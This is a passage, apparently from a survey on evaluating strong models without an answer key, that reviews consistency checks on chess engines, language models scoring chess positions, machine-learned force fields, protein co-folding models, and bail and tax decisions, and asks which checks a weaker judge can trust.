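These two rates are not directly comparable. Fluri and colleagues applied seven transformations to each pawnless position and recorded the largest difference, so each position had seven chances to produce a violation. This explains at most part of the gap, since 0.6% spread over seven comparisons is still about 0.09% each, nine times the rate for colour swaps. The random positions were also unlike those that arise in normal play. Another reason is probably that Leela's neural network receives each board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a position and its colour swap give it nearly the same input. A low violation rate can therefore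 result from how the engine encodes its input rather than from accurate evaluations.

In the examples of failures that Fluri and colleagues published, rotating the board or swapping the colours changed the estimated winning chance by up to 69 percentage points. In one position from a master game, Leela blundered. It gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. A judge could have discovered the problem by making the move and reading the new score.

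In the recommended-move check, one position in 500 had a difference above 0.25. An engine that makes 40 moves per game would reach such a position about once every twelve games if its games resembled this sample.

### More search and directed search

Longer searches made Leela more consistent. With a single node, which means no search beyond the network's first estimate, 11.2% of recommended moves changed the score by more than 0.25. The rate fell to 0.5% at 100 nodes, 0.2% at 400 and 0.03% at 3,200.

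Fluri and colleagues consider this improvement slow. When the search grew eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the number of violations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of violation counted. Each doubling of the search therefore removed about 30% to 47% of the violations. If that trend continued, cutting the remaining violations tenfold would require 13 to 78 times as much search. But Leela can search far more than 3,200 nodes in a tournament, so the rates do not describe the engine at its strongest.

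If errors become rarer as engines improve, random sampling has to check more boards to find each one. Fluri and colleagues instead tried a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates through selection and small random changes. It began with 1,000 random pawnless boards and measured how much Leela's score changed when each board was rotated by 180 degrees. The boards with the largest changes had the best chance of surviving. The algorithm then exchanged pieces between pairs of survivors and altered each board slightly, for example by moving one piece to an empty square. After at most 20 generations it started again with new boards, and it repeated this process until it had examined 50,000 boards.

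For this test, Leela searched 1,600 nodes per position. Random sampling of 50,000 boards found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of them, or about five boards. The genetic algorithm found them in 0.09%, or about 45 boards. Two repeat runs of the algorithm gave 0.2% and 0.08%, and one of them produced a difference above 1, larger than any in the random sample. Differences above 0.05 fell from 15.0% to about 9% because the algorithm concentrated on the severe cases.

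The algorithm deliberately looked for odd positions, so the higher rate does not mean that Leela is less reliable in real games. The algorithm is useful to a judge because it needs only the engine's scores. It does not need to know which side is winning or have access to Leela's internal workings.

Fluri and colleagues repeated their four checks on Stockfish 15.1, another superhuman engine, and again found violations of every rule. When Stockfish used its neural network, its scores differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of colour swaps and 5.1% of recommended moves. They caution against comparing these figures with Leela's. Stockfish reports a 100% winning chance whenever its confidence is high enough, while Leela reports 100% only for a forced checkmate, so the same kind of disagreement can look larger in Stockfish.

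Stockfish's older evaluation, which human experts wrote by hand, was more consistent than the neural network, with an inconsistency rate of 1.4% under colour swaps. But Fluri and colleagues had matched both versions to Leela's playing strength, so the older one searched 4.1 million nodes and the neural one 81,000. When they limited the older version to 81,000 nodes, its inconsistency rate rose to 4.5% under colour swaps and from 1.2% to 12.4% under board transformations. Most of its consistency had apparently come from the longer search.

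### The dispute over Stockfish

Two other groups have disagreed about what such violations show about Stockfish. Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues began the dispute with *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2023). They tested more than 40,000 positions, according to Hu and colleagues, and found notable violations of every rule. The positions included random boards, endgames, checkmate puzzles and positions from real games. Stockfish searched to a depth of 10 plies, or about five moves by each side.

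Their rules included the colour swap, a left-right reflection, a diagonal reflection for boards without pawns, and a version of the recommended-move check. They also used a monotonicity rule: replacing a rook or a bishop with a queen cannot make a position worse for its owner. This rule has exceptions, even though a queen can make every move that a rook or a bishop can. In the Saavedra position, an endgame study from 1895, White can win by promoting a pawn to a rook. If White promotes to a queen instead, Black gives up a rook, and capturing it leaves Black without a legal move, which is a draw by stalemate. The check would therefore report an error for an engine that correctly scored the rook above the queen.

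Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A gap of 100 centipawns matters little between scores of 1,000 and 1,100, because a side with either lead will win just as surely, but an advantage of 150 is much more comfortable than one of 50. Méndez and colleagues therefore set two tolerances, one for the absolute gap and one for the gap relative to the size of the scores, and counted a pair as a violation only if it exceeded both.

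Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reran the experiment in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) and obtained nearly the same results. In the colour-swap test, 30.9% of positions failed at a tolerance of 10 centipawns and a 5% relative gap, and 10.5% still failed at 100 centipawns and a 50% relative gap. The monotonicity rule produced very few violations, so its flaw matters little to the dispute.

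Martin and colleagues suspected, however, that a depth of 10 was too shallow to be a fair test. Four titled players they interviewed, including two grandmasters, agreed, and some normally used depths of 25 to 30. The researchers first increased the depth to 15 and 20 on the original positions, expecting fewer violations. Instead, the violation rate for colour swaps rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the tolerances, and the rate for left-right reflections fell by only 1.9.

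Violations became rarer when they combined deeper search with realistic positions. On the roughly 600 positions from real games in the original set, increasing the search depth from 10 to 20 cut the colour-swap violation rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points. They then collected 21,000 positions from games on the chess website Lichess, with players ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, the left-right reflection check failed on 3.4% of these positions, averaged over the tolerances, and on almost none when the tolerance was above 30 centipawns. Switching to Stockfish 16 reduced the violations somewhat further.

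Martin and colleagues also let the engine search each of 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes. In every case, they found a depth beyond which the violations stopped.

### Why the order of moves matters

Martin and colleagues then looked for the cause in Stockfish's source code. The program generates legal moves in an order that depends on their squares, so transforming the board changes the order, even when each move is matched with its transformed counterpart.

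In a simple chess program, the order in which moves are searched would not affect the score. The standard search method, alpha-beta pruning, skips only moves that cannot change the result of a fixed-depth search. Stockfish adds shortcuts based on rough estimates, such as searching moves less deeply if they come late in the list. If a good move comes early on one board and its counterpart comes late on the other, the engine can search the two to different depths and reach different scores.

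To test this explanation, Martin and colleagues modified Stockfish to generate corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At depth 10, this eliminated 95.4% of the colour-swap differences on random positions and 64.5% of those on Lichess positions without castling. They concluded that the behaviour was "a feature, not a bug". The initial order is arbitrary, and forcing it to be symmetrical would slow the engine down without making it play better.

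The explanation is much less complete at depth 20, where the same modification removed only 10.0% of the differences on random positions and 4.9% on Lichess positions. If differences reduced to less than 0.4 pawns also count as explained, the share rises to about half in both sets. In 0.4% of the Lichess positions, the gap was very large because Stockfish had found a forced checkmate on one board and missed it on the equivalent one. Using the same order fixed about 60% of those cases. Martin and colleagues could not explain the rest, but suspect that many involve positions where one side is winning easily and the exact score no longer matters.

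### Which errors matter

One of their own examples, a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, is harder to dismiss. Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns at depth 20. After a colour swap, White's score should have been −0.66, but Stockfish gave −2.17, a decisive advantage for Black. Mathieu Acher, one of the four researchers, wrote in *Metamorphic Testing, Reproducibility, and a Curious Chess Engine Mystery* that this "shouldn't happen".

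The gap was also temporary. With medium tolerances, the two evaluations agreed at every depth from 12 to 19, disagreed at 20, 22 and 24, and agreed again at every depth from 25 to 30, where the test ended. A judge who ran the check at depth 19 would have found no disagreement and might have assumed that the search had settled.

Defenders of the checks answer the claim that these are not bugs by pointing to the wrong scores. In the Carlsen position, the two scores should be equal in size but differ by 1.51 pawns, so at least one is wrong by at least half of that, or about 0.75 pawns. That score is still wrong even though move order caused the discrepancy. Martin and colleagues write that a depth of 10 may produce "false violations", but where the boards really are equivalent, the check has detected an actual error that a deeper search would correct.

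The two sides can agree on all of this because they define a fault differently. Stockfish's developers want to know about mistakes in the code that are worth fixing. A judge wants to know whether to trust a particular score, so a wrong score is a problem even if the program works as designed. Martin and colleagues found only one short discussion of the original study's findings among Stockfish's developers, and no resulting change to the engine. That is good evidence that the violations did not help the developers, but little evidence about their value to someone relying on the scores.

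Still, the judge learns little from a violation if the errors are too small to affect a decision. Almost every score from a chess engine is an estimate, so the judge would already expect at least one of two scores to be inexact. The size of the gap matters more, and so does the position. The players Martin and colleagues interviewed said that a change of 0.3 pawns can be significant in a quiet opening, while even a loss of five pawns may be acceptable in a chaotic position that humans find hard to play. The Leela blunder shows that a violation can expose a losing move, but neither Fluri and colleagues nor Martin and colleagues counted how often this happens.

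The most useful lesson from the dispute is that a judge should test a model with the same amount of computation it will have in use, and on realistic cases as well as artificial ones. Martin and colleagues recommend stating the search depth as part of the rule, since a player who will run an engine to depth 30 may learn nothing from a violation at depth 10.

### Language models as chess evaluators

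Acher suggests that symmetry checks might be more useful for systems that don't search deeply, such as language models that play chess. Hu and colleagues tested six such models in November 2025: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 Turbo and DeepSeek Chat. Only Gemini reasoned before answering.

The models received each position as a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, which lists the pieces row by row, and had to give a score in centipawns. Hu and colleagues used 500 pairs of positions for each transformation. They called a pair consistent if its scores differed by no more than 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. A colour swap changes the sign of the score, so they adjusted for that before comparing.

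All six models failed badly when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. The share of consistent pairs ranged from 1.6% for DeepSeek to 10.6% for Grok. They failed in different ways. GPT-5.1 usually gave ordinary scores to both boards, but the scores differed by more than 300 centipawns in 352 of 366 such pairs. Claude reported a forced checkmate on at least one board in 274 pairs, although Stockfish had found none at depth 10. Grok left at least one board without a score in 387 pairs.

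The models often explained why they gave no score. Across the six models, 1,324 answers described a rotated position as illegal or impossible, and 818 of them said that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king on each side. The models refused to score the same boards only 355 times before rotation, compared with 1,367 times after. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models were used to text in which the black pieces come first and the white pieces last, as they do near the start of a normal game. Rotation reverses this pattern, and the models apparently misread the board before evaluating it.

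A check on wording alone would have missed most of this failure in GPT-5.1. When Hu and colleagues replaced the notation with an equivalent description in ordinary English, GPT-5.1 gave consistent scores for 97.4% of the pairs. After rotation, only 14 of 500 pairs (2.8%) were consistent. The two tests used different positions, and the pawnless boards were much stranger, so rotation may not account for the entire gap. But the contrast supports the main argument for domain invariances, which is that a model can nearly always give consistent answers when a question is reworded and still fail when the board changes in a way that should not matter.

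### Imperfect pairs

Some pairs in this study were not exactly equivalent. In 223 of the 500 rotation pairs and 349 of the 500 left-right reflection pairs, the original position included castling rights that the transformed position lacked. A careful evaluator could correctly give the two positions in such a pair different scores.

Hu and colleagues used Stockfish to limit the problem. They kept a pair of boards only if Stockfish's scores at depth 10 were within 80 centipawns of each other and its estimated winning chances differed by no more than five percentage points. The models were allowed a difference of 300 centipawns, so a lost castling right should rarely have caused a failure on its own. But this solution requires a stronger evaluator to vet the test. Nobody would have one for a model that surpassed every existing system, so the judge would have to get the conditions right from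 the start.

The rotation result holds even without the Stockfish filter. If the judge discards all 223 doubtful pairs, 277 exact ones remain. Grok, the most consistent model, had 53 consistent pairs in total, so it failed on at least 224 of the 277, or 81%. The reflection result is less secure because only 151 of its pairs were exact. DeepSeek failed on 120 of the 500 reflections, and without the filter, all 120 could have been doubtful pairs.

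The colour swap does not have this problem, since the two sides exchange their castling rights. The average gap under the swap ranged from 199 centipawns for Claude to 786 for Grok. These gaps are therefore the cleanest evidence in the study that the models' scores depended on how the position appeared on the board.

### Does stability track accuracy?

Hu and colleagues also compared the models' consistency with their accuracy, judged against Stockfish's evaluations. They measured consistency by the average gap between scores in four tests: the colour swap, the left-right reflection, the change of wording, and a test on pairs of positions one move apart. They left out rotation because its averages were misleading. These averages could include only pairs with two ordinary scores, which for DeepSeek meant 32 of 500. GPT-5.1 had the worst average on rotation, mainly because it gave ordinary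 scores where the other models refused to answer or announced checkmate. Hu and colleagues recommend reporting every refusal and checkmate score alongside the average, so that a model cannot appear more consistent by failing to answer.

| Model | Average gap between paired scores (centipawns) | Average distance from Stockfish (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 186 | 362 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 194 | 330 |
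| Kimi K2 Turbo | 207 | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 253 | 443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 586 | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 637 | 736 |

The two rankings match except that GPT-5.1 and Claude swap the top two places. This is encouraging for a judge without an answer key, but six models are too few to establish a general rule.

The first column, however, depends partly on Stockfish. In the test on positions one move apart, Hu and colleagues compared the change in a model's score with the change in Stockfish's, so a model did better by agreeing with the engine. Without that test, the averages of the other three keep the first four models in the same order, but Gemini and Grok change places, at 595 and 593 centipawns. The consistency checks alone therefore clearly separate the four more accurate models from the other two, but do not show which of those two is worse.

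## Invariances that rest on physical laws or legal principles

Physical laws and legal principles are not true by stipulation, as the rules of chess are, so checks based on them need a different kind of support. Physics is the easier place to start because researchers can usually obtain the right answers with some effort and then measure how much harm a violation does. Nobody can measure this directly for a model that outperforms every expert.

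### Two rules for simulated atoms

In molecular dynamics, chemists simulate a liquid or a crystal by calculating the force on every atom, moving all the atoms a tiny distance and repeating, often millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces are accurate but slow, so researchers train neural networks to predict the forces from examples.

Two physical rules constrain predictions of a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. One is rotation invariance, which means that rotating the molecule in empty space leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. A judge can test this by rotating the input and comparing the outputs, much as with a chessboard.

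The other rule is energy conservation. The forces between atoms follow the slopes of an energy landscape, as gravity pulls a ball downhill. If the atoms move along any path and return to where they started, they are back at the same height, so the forces have done no work overall:

W = ∮ Σⱼ fⱼ · drⱼ = 0

Here fⱼ is the force on atom j, drⱼ is a small displacement of that atom, and the circle on the integral sign means the path is a closed loop.

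Even a simple force can break this rule. Suppose a model predicts that a particle x centimetres to the right of a wall feels an upward push of strength x. The particle starts at the foot of the wall and moves right, up, left and back down around a square with one-centimetre sides. The push does one unit of work on the way up and none on the way down, where x is zero, so each lap creates one unit of energy from nothing.

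Developers can guarantee that the work around a loop is zero by having the network predict the energy and then calculating the forces from the energy's slope. Physicists call such forces conservative. Predicting the forces directly is typically two to three times faster but doesn't provide this guarantee.

### What broken rotation symmetry costs

Michele Ceriotti's group at EPFL has studied what happens when models break each rule. In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) tested the Point Edge Transformer (PET), a network whose design does not enforce rotation invariance. They trained it on 1,593 snapshots of water, randomly rotating them so that the network could learn the symmetry.

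Their hardest test was a single water molecule in a vacuum, because the training data contained only water in bulk. With nothing around it to exert a force, the molecule should have kept a constant angular momentum, but the model's errors produced a small twisting force that slowly turned the molecule's axis of rotation. The molecule also slightly favoured some orientations, although the energy differences between them were a fraction of its thermal energy.

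In liquid water, these effects almost vanished. Langer and colleagues simulated 512 molecules for a nanosecond and found hardly any preferred direction. Averaging the model's predictions over 36 orientations, which removes most of the asymmetry, made no statistically significant difference to the liquid's structure or the speed at which molecules diffused. The model also did well on ice, where different arrangements of the hydrogen atoms differ in energy by only about 0.3 millielectronvolts (meV) per molecule. The broken symmetry changed these differences by about 0.02 meV. Still, Langer and colleagues warn that testing cannot rule out a rare input on which such a model fails badly.

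*How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, compared the error that rotation reveals with the total error, using a PET model trained on a much wider range of materials. The median ratio was 10% for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for stresses, so rotation errors were a minor part of the model's total error.

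Violations of an invariance can still show a judge which outputs to check. Domina and colleagues also rotated the inputs to a model that classifies particle tracks in a neutrino detector. Most classifications stayed the same, and those that changed were mainly in fine structures where the model was unreliable anyway.

### Forces that create energy

Breaking energy conservation did far more damage. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) trained two versions of PET on water, one with conservative forces and one that predicted forces directly. The direct version was faster, but its force error was about 30% higher. In a constant-energy simulation that started near room temperature, it heated the water by about seven degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). At that rate, the water would pass its boiling point after about ten picoseconds, a hundredth of the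 length of the one-nanosecond run in the rotation study.

ORB, a general-purpose model that also predicts forces directly, heated the water about ten times faster still. It was more accurate than two conservative general-purpose models in the same study, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have preferred it to them.

Bigi and colleagues also ran the closed-loop test by turning and deforming one molecule in liquid water, then returning it to its starting position, while keeping all the others fixed. The forces from the conservative models did zero total work, to within the computer's precision. The table shows the results for the four models that predicted forces directly. For comparison, the thermal energy scale at room temperature is about 26 meV.

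| Model | Work around the loop (meV) | Asymmetry λ |
|---|---|---|
| ORB | 15 | 0.015 |
| PET, direct version | 132 | 0.004 |
| Equiformer (larger version for the loop) | −241 | 0.017 |
| SOAP-BPNN, direct version | −410 | 0.032 |

Every non-zero result in the middle column proves an error, but ranking the models by that column is misleading. ORB did the least work around the loop, yet the water heated up much faster in its simulation than in PET's. A loop tests only one of countless possible paths, and Bigi and colleagues consider the choice arbitrary. They trust the energy drift of a whole simulation more.

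The last column comes from a test that needs no path. If forces are conservative, moving atom a slightly to the right changes the upward force on atom b by exactly as much as moving b slightly upward changes the rightward force on a. The same holds for every pair of directions, including two directions for a single atom. The push beside the wall fails this test, since it grows as the particle moves right, while the rightward force stays at zero as the particle moves up. If J is the table of all these responses and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, the asymmetry is

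λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

λ is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part. PET had the lowest λ of the four models, and Bigi and colleagues found that λ roughly tracked how stable the models were in simulations. The drawback is that calculating J for N atoms can take 3N evaluations of the model.

Simulators often control temperature with a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes heat. A thermostat that rescaled the speeds of all the atoms together kept ORB's average temperature within about one degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. A judge who checked only the average would have missed this. A thermostat that acted on each atom separately worked better, but at its strongest setting it slowed diffusion about fivefold, so the simulation had to run longer, which cancelled the advantage of faster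 predictions.

Violating energy conservation probably does more harm than violating rotational symmetry because the errors combine differently. Molecules in a liquid tumble through every orientation, so errors that depend on orientation can partly cancel. Ordinary simulations also break energy conservation slightly because they move atoms in finite steps, but those errors fluctuate around a steady level, whereas non-conservative forces kept adding energy. Averaging over rotations can also restore rotational symmetry to any desired accuracy, given enough computation, but no similar averaging makes directly predicted forces conservative.

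Bigi and colleagues recommend a model that can produce both direct and conservative forces. In their tests, correcting the direct forces with conservative ones every eighth step gave almost the same results as a fully conservative simulation and took about 20% longer than using direct forces alone.

### When a violation matters

Later work suggests that the importance of energy conservation depends on how a model is used. *ADAPT* (2025) defends a model with separate networks for energy and force, which found stable arrangements of atoms better than a leading energy-conserving model. This task, called relaxation, ends when the atoms settle, so small energy errors have less time to build up. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, accepts predicting forces directly for some relaxations, but warns that the search may never settle and that failing to conserve energy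 affects many properties in molecular dynamics.

*Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) recommends testing direct-force models for closed-loop work and energy drift. It limits the drift test to suitable simulations, since a thermostat or an outside force legitimately changes the energy.

Energy drift can also expose faults other than predicting forces directly. In *From Evaluation to Design* (2026), a model calculated its forces from an energy but still did not conserve energy, because its list of neighbouring atoms changed abruptly as atoms moved. A version with a smooth list did conserve energy. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) reports that an under-trained copy of a model drifted over a hundred times more than the finished one, although both had the same design.

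The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect. In *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated 474 atoms at the interface between lithium metal and a battery electrolyte. They started two runs from the same arrangement with the same total kinetic energy, but the atoms moved in different directions. After a quarter of a femtosecond, the largest force error was 11.6% greater in one run than in the other, yet the force errors in that run had done 36.1% less work. A second arrangement gave the same kind of reversal. This happens because a force does work only along the direction of motion, so a large sideways error can transfer less energy than a small error along the path.

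Kang and colleagues used conservative forces, so their models would pass the closed-loop test. A conservative model conserves the energy it predicts, but the energy given by the accurate quantum calculation can still change.

A judge can learn little from a violation rate without knowing which law the model broke and what the predictions are for. Small rotation errors in a water model may be tolerable, but a fault in its forces that looks just as small can make a long simulation useless.

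### When the prediction should change

A judge can also use physical knowledge to recognize when an answer should change. AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict the shape of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule (such as a drug) that binds to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these models on CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP.

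Masters and colleagues altered the 11 amino acids closest to the ATP in three ways. The first version replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, to remove most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. The second filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanine, and the third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. They expected ATP to leave the pocket, but the models mostly kept it there or nearby, sometimes with atoms overlapping. When they made similar changes to 285 protein-ligand pairs, AlphaFold 3 left the ligand in its original position in more than half of the cases it had first predicted correctly.

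These results seem damning until one asks what should have happened. Masters and colleagues ran physical simulations to find out, and estimated how often the ligand would be bound:

| Version | Probability of being bound |
|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | 61% |
| Pocket replaced with glycine | 42% |
| Pocket filled with phenylalanine | 0% |
| Pocket replaced with dissimilar amino acids | 0% |
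| Glucose and its protein, unaltered | 91% |
| Glucose with one methyl group added | 81% |
| Glucose with two methyl groups added | 6% |

The phenylalanine and dissimilar versions are convincing tests, but the glycine version is not, because ATP would still bind much of the time. The glucose experiment has the same problem. It adds methyl groups, small clusters of carbon and hydrogen that weaken glucose's binding to its protein. After the first was added, Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket, while the other three models left it roughly in place. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with the expected response, but their own simulations suggest the other three were probably right. A judge who relied on the experts' expectation would therefore probably have marked three correct predictions as errors and accepted an incorrect one.

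Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested AlphaFold 3 on 200 proteins with mutations meant to disrupt each protein as much as possible. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, with 40% of the amino acids replaced.

That alone is weak evidence of an error, because related proteins in nature often share a fold even when most of their amino acids differ. A better test used 15 proteins that experiments had shown to switch between folds. Feldman and colleagues mutated the regions known to cause the switch, and AlphaFold 3's predictions again changed little. The predictions of another model, ESMFold, changed much more in response to mutations, but Feldman and colleagues leave open whether the new structures were correct.

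Despite these failures, such models may have learned some physics. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, sampled the full range of shapes that a newer model, Boltz-2, can produce, including rare ones. The model reproduced physically reasonable changes of shape but favoured structures close to its training data, which suggests that it combines learned physics with memorisation.

### Bail and human-rights decisions

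Legal checks are not backed by quantum calculations or simulations. Fluri and colleagues tested whether a worse criminal record could earn a suspect bail. They took the files of 1,560 real suspects from data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending. They made ten altered versions of each file, some better and some worse, by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony, and kept everything else the same.

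GPT-3.5-turbo then decided whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail on the original record and approved it on a worse one. Because each suspect had ten altered files, the rate per file could be as low as 0.5%. GPT-3.5-turbo is also several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

Fluri and colleagues think the model was fairly consistent because each file contained only a few facts, which made a simple rule easy to follow. But a model can pass this check by following a simple rule that is bad law. For example, a model that denied bail to everyone would pass perfectly because it would never reverse a denial.

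Their human-rights experiment tested a smaller language model trained to predict whether the facts of a case showed a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction flipped only in cases where the model's predicted probability of a violation had already been close to 50%.

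They then reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight. The rewording flipped half of the "no violation" predictions but only 7% of the "violation" ones, which they interpret as a strong bias towards finding violations. A judge without access to the model's internal weights could not have chosen the facts this way, and random rewording would have made the model look much more reliable.

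Checking the paraphrases takes legal knowledge. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, distinguishes between depriving people of their liberty and restricting their movement, so a paraphrase that blurred the two could change the correct decision.

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) was a direct forerunner of the bail test. It introduced a language for writing rules that link several runs of a model. One rule was that adding felonies to a person's record should not lower the predicted risk of reoffending. Of 12 rules for models trained on the COMPAS data, a neural network broke seven and a decision tree broke six. Earlier, *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) had developed an automatic search for monotonicity failures and tried it on 90 models.

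The felony rule looks like the bail rule but needs different support. It assumes that people with more felonies reoffend more often, all else equal, and data could show that this is false for some groups. A risk model that broke the rule might therefore have found a real pattern. The bail rule is about how a court should treat people, so such a pattern would not justify a bail model that broke it.

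### The a fortiori principle

The philosopher John Horty's theories of precedent give the bail rule a more exact legal basis. His result model writes the two-way monotonicity of precedent in terms of sets. If the plaintiff won a case with factors P in her favour and D against her, she must also win a case with factors P′ and D′ whenever

P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D

The symbol ⊆ means that every factor in the first set is also in the second. The bail test has this form if we treat the prosecution as the plaintiff. A further crime adds to the case for detention without adding any argument for the suspect, so the denial of bail should stand.

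*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* explains that Horty's reason model also uses the grounds that the court gave. Suppose a company wins a trade-secret case because the defendant signed a confidentiality agreement and the company had good security, even though competitors could have worked out the secret themselves. In a later case, there is an agreement but no security. The result model does not settle this case, because the company has lost an advantage. But if the first court stated that the agreement alone outweighed the fact that competitors could find the secret, then under the reason model the company must win again. A judge who can read court opinions correctly therefore has more rules to test.

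Real precedents can conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two decisions in which the plaintiff won the first case but lost the second, even though the second was stronger for the plaintiff. A third case can then match both precedents, so the principle requires each side to win, and no model could satisfy a check based on both decisions.

The order of decisions may matter too. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* uses a defamation example, in which a defendant who damaged someone's honour is guilty unless the allegation was true. In the formal system it analyses, adding a ruling to the case law can change the result of a later case, even if the existing case law already predicted that ruling.

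### Facts that count for both sides

The a fortiori principle is harder to apply when a fact favours both sides. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered the death sentence of a Texas man with an intellectual disability and a history of childhood abuse. The Court called this evidence a two-edged sword because it could make him less blameworthy but also suggest that he would be dangerous in future. A tester who listed the disability only as a point for the defence would report an error whenever adding it led a model to a harsher sentence. But the model might be giving more weight to future danger, which Texas law required the jury to consider.

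Even a longer criminal record can count both for and against releasing a suspect on bail. US federal law requires judges deciding on bail to consider a suspect's criminal history and record of appearing in court. An extra prosecution makes the history worse, but if the suspect attended every hearing, it is also evidence that he will return for trial. Fluri and colleagues' test largely avoids this problem because its files listed the number and type of crimes but not court appearances. The check would be less sound if the files included them.

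Tax law offers cases with exact answers. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, argue that because US law follows precedent, testers can judge tax software by comparing similar taxpayers. Working with tax experts, they wrote 16 rules for these comparisons for the 2020 tax year and used them to test OpenTaxSolver, an open-source program. Among other faults, they found that it did not properly apply the income limit for the earned income tax credit, which supports workers on low and moderate incomes.

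One of their example rules is that, if two taxpayers differ only in age, the older one should get at least as much money back. Correct software would have broken this rule in 2020. The rule seems plausible because people aged 65 and over can deduct more from their taxable income, but that year workers without children lost the earned income credit at 65. Someone earning $7,000 owed no income tax to begin with, so the larger deduction was worth nothing, while the lost credit was worth over $500.

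Legal rules can also go out of date. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used the rule that married people who file separately cannot claim the earned income credit. The rule was correct for 2018 through 2020, but they had to revise it for 2021 because the law had changed. Anyone who checked a 2021 program against the old rule would have reported a fault when the program followed the new law.

Developers have begun to apply these checks to language models. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) uses language-model agents to produce tax software and tests the result by comparing several related taxpayers at once. One rule is that a taxpayer with a higher income owes at least as much tax as one with a lower income. This follows from the tax rates, but credits can reverse it. In 2020, a parent with one child who earned $5,000 received an earned income credit of about $1,700, while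 one who earned $10,000 received about $3,400. Neither owed income tax before credits, so the higher earner had the lower tax bill after the credit. A tester can avoid this problem by applying the rule to tax before credits, which does not fall as income rises.

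## Which rules a weaker judge can still certify

Experts or simulations could expose the faulty tax and protein checks in the previous section. A judge who is weaker than the model, and has nobody stronger to ask, must establish four things before trusting a check:

1. The rule is true.
2. The linked inputs meet the rule's conditions.
3. The judge has understood the outputs, so that an apparent contradiction is a real one.
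4. Nothing except the model could be to blame for a violation.

For a rule P ⟹ Q, Fluri and colleagues require that people can verify both P and Q, which covers steps 2 and 3. Step 1 concerns the implication from P to Q.

The more conditions a test case must meet, the less likely it is to be valid. *SANE* (2026), a method for generating checks on language models that grade text, counts a case as valid only if the rule suits the grader's purpose, the text makes the intended change, and the expected relation applies to that case. If each condition holds 95% of the time when the earlier ones do, about 86% of the cases are valid.

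Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, looked at which steps fail in practice. They collected 191 rules from earlier papers, applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests, and examined 967 of the reported violations by hand. Only 62% were real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input (step 2). For example, a misspelling rule turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, which changed the question too much. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs (step 3). Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, but a program that compares texts for similarity can treat "son" and "successor" as contradictory answers.

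The reviewers called the rule itself nonsensical in only one of the 967 cases, but that figure depends on how one distinguishes a false rule from a misapplied one. If a tester replaces "great" with "superb" in a film review, a good model may rate the review as more positive. One could say either that the rule about synonyms is false or that the two words are not synonyms. Cho and colleagues contrast such rules with x² = (−x)², where a program can change the sign exactly and the equality needs no interpretation.

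### Writing a true negation

The negation rule is sound, but writing a true negation takes care. A forecasting question usually comes with a paragraph of resolution criteria defining what counts as a Yes, and the tester has to negate those as well as the title.

Paleka and colleagues reproduce a question from the forecasting site Metaculus that a tester could easily negate incorrectly. Its title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but its criteria accept a landing on or before 31 December 2030. A tester working from the title might write the negation as "Will 2030 begin without such a landing?" A landing in June 2030 would make the answer to both questions Yes, so a careful forecaster could properly give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

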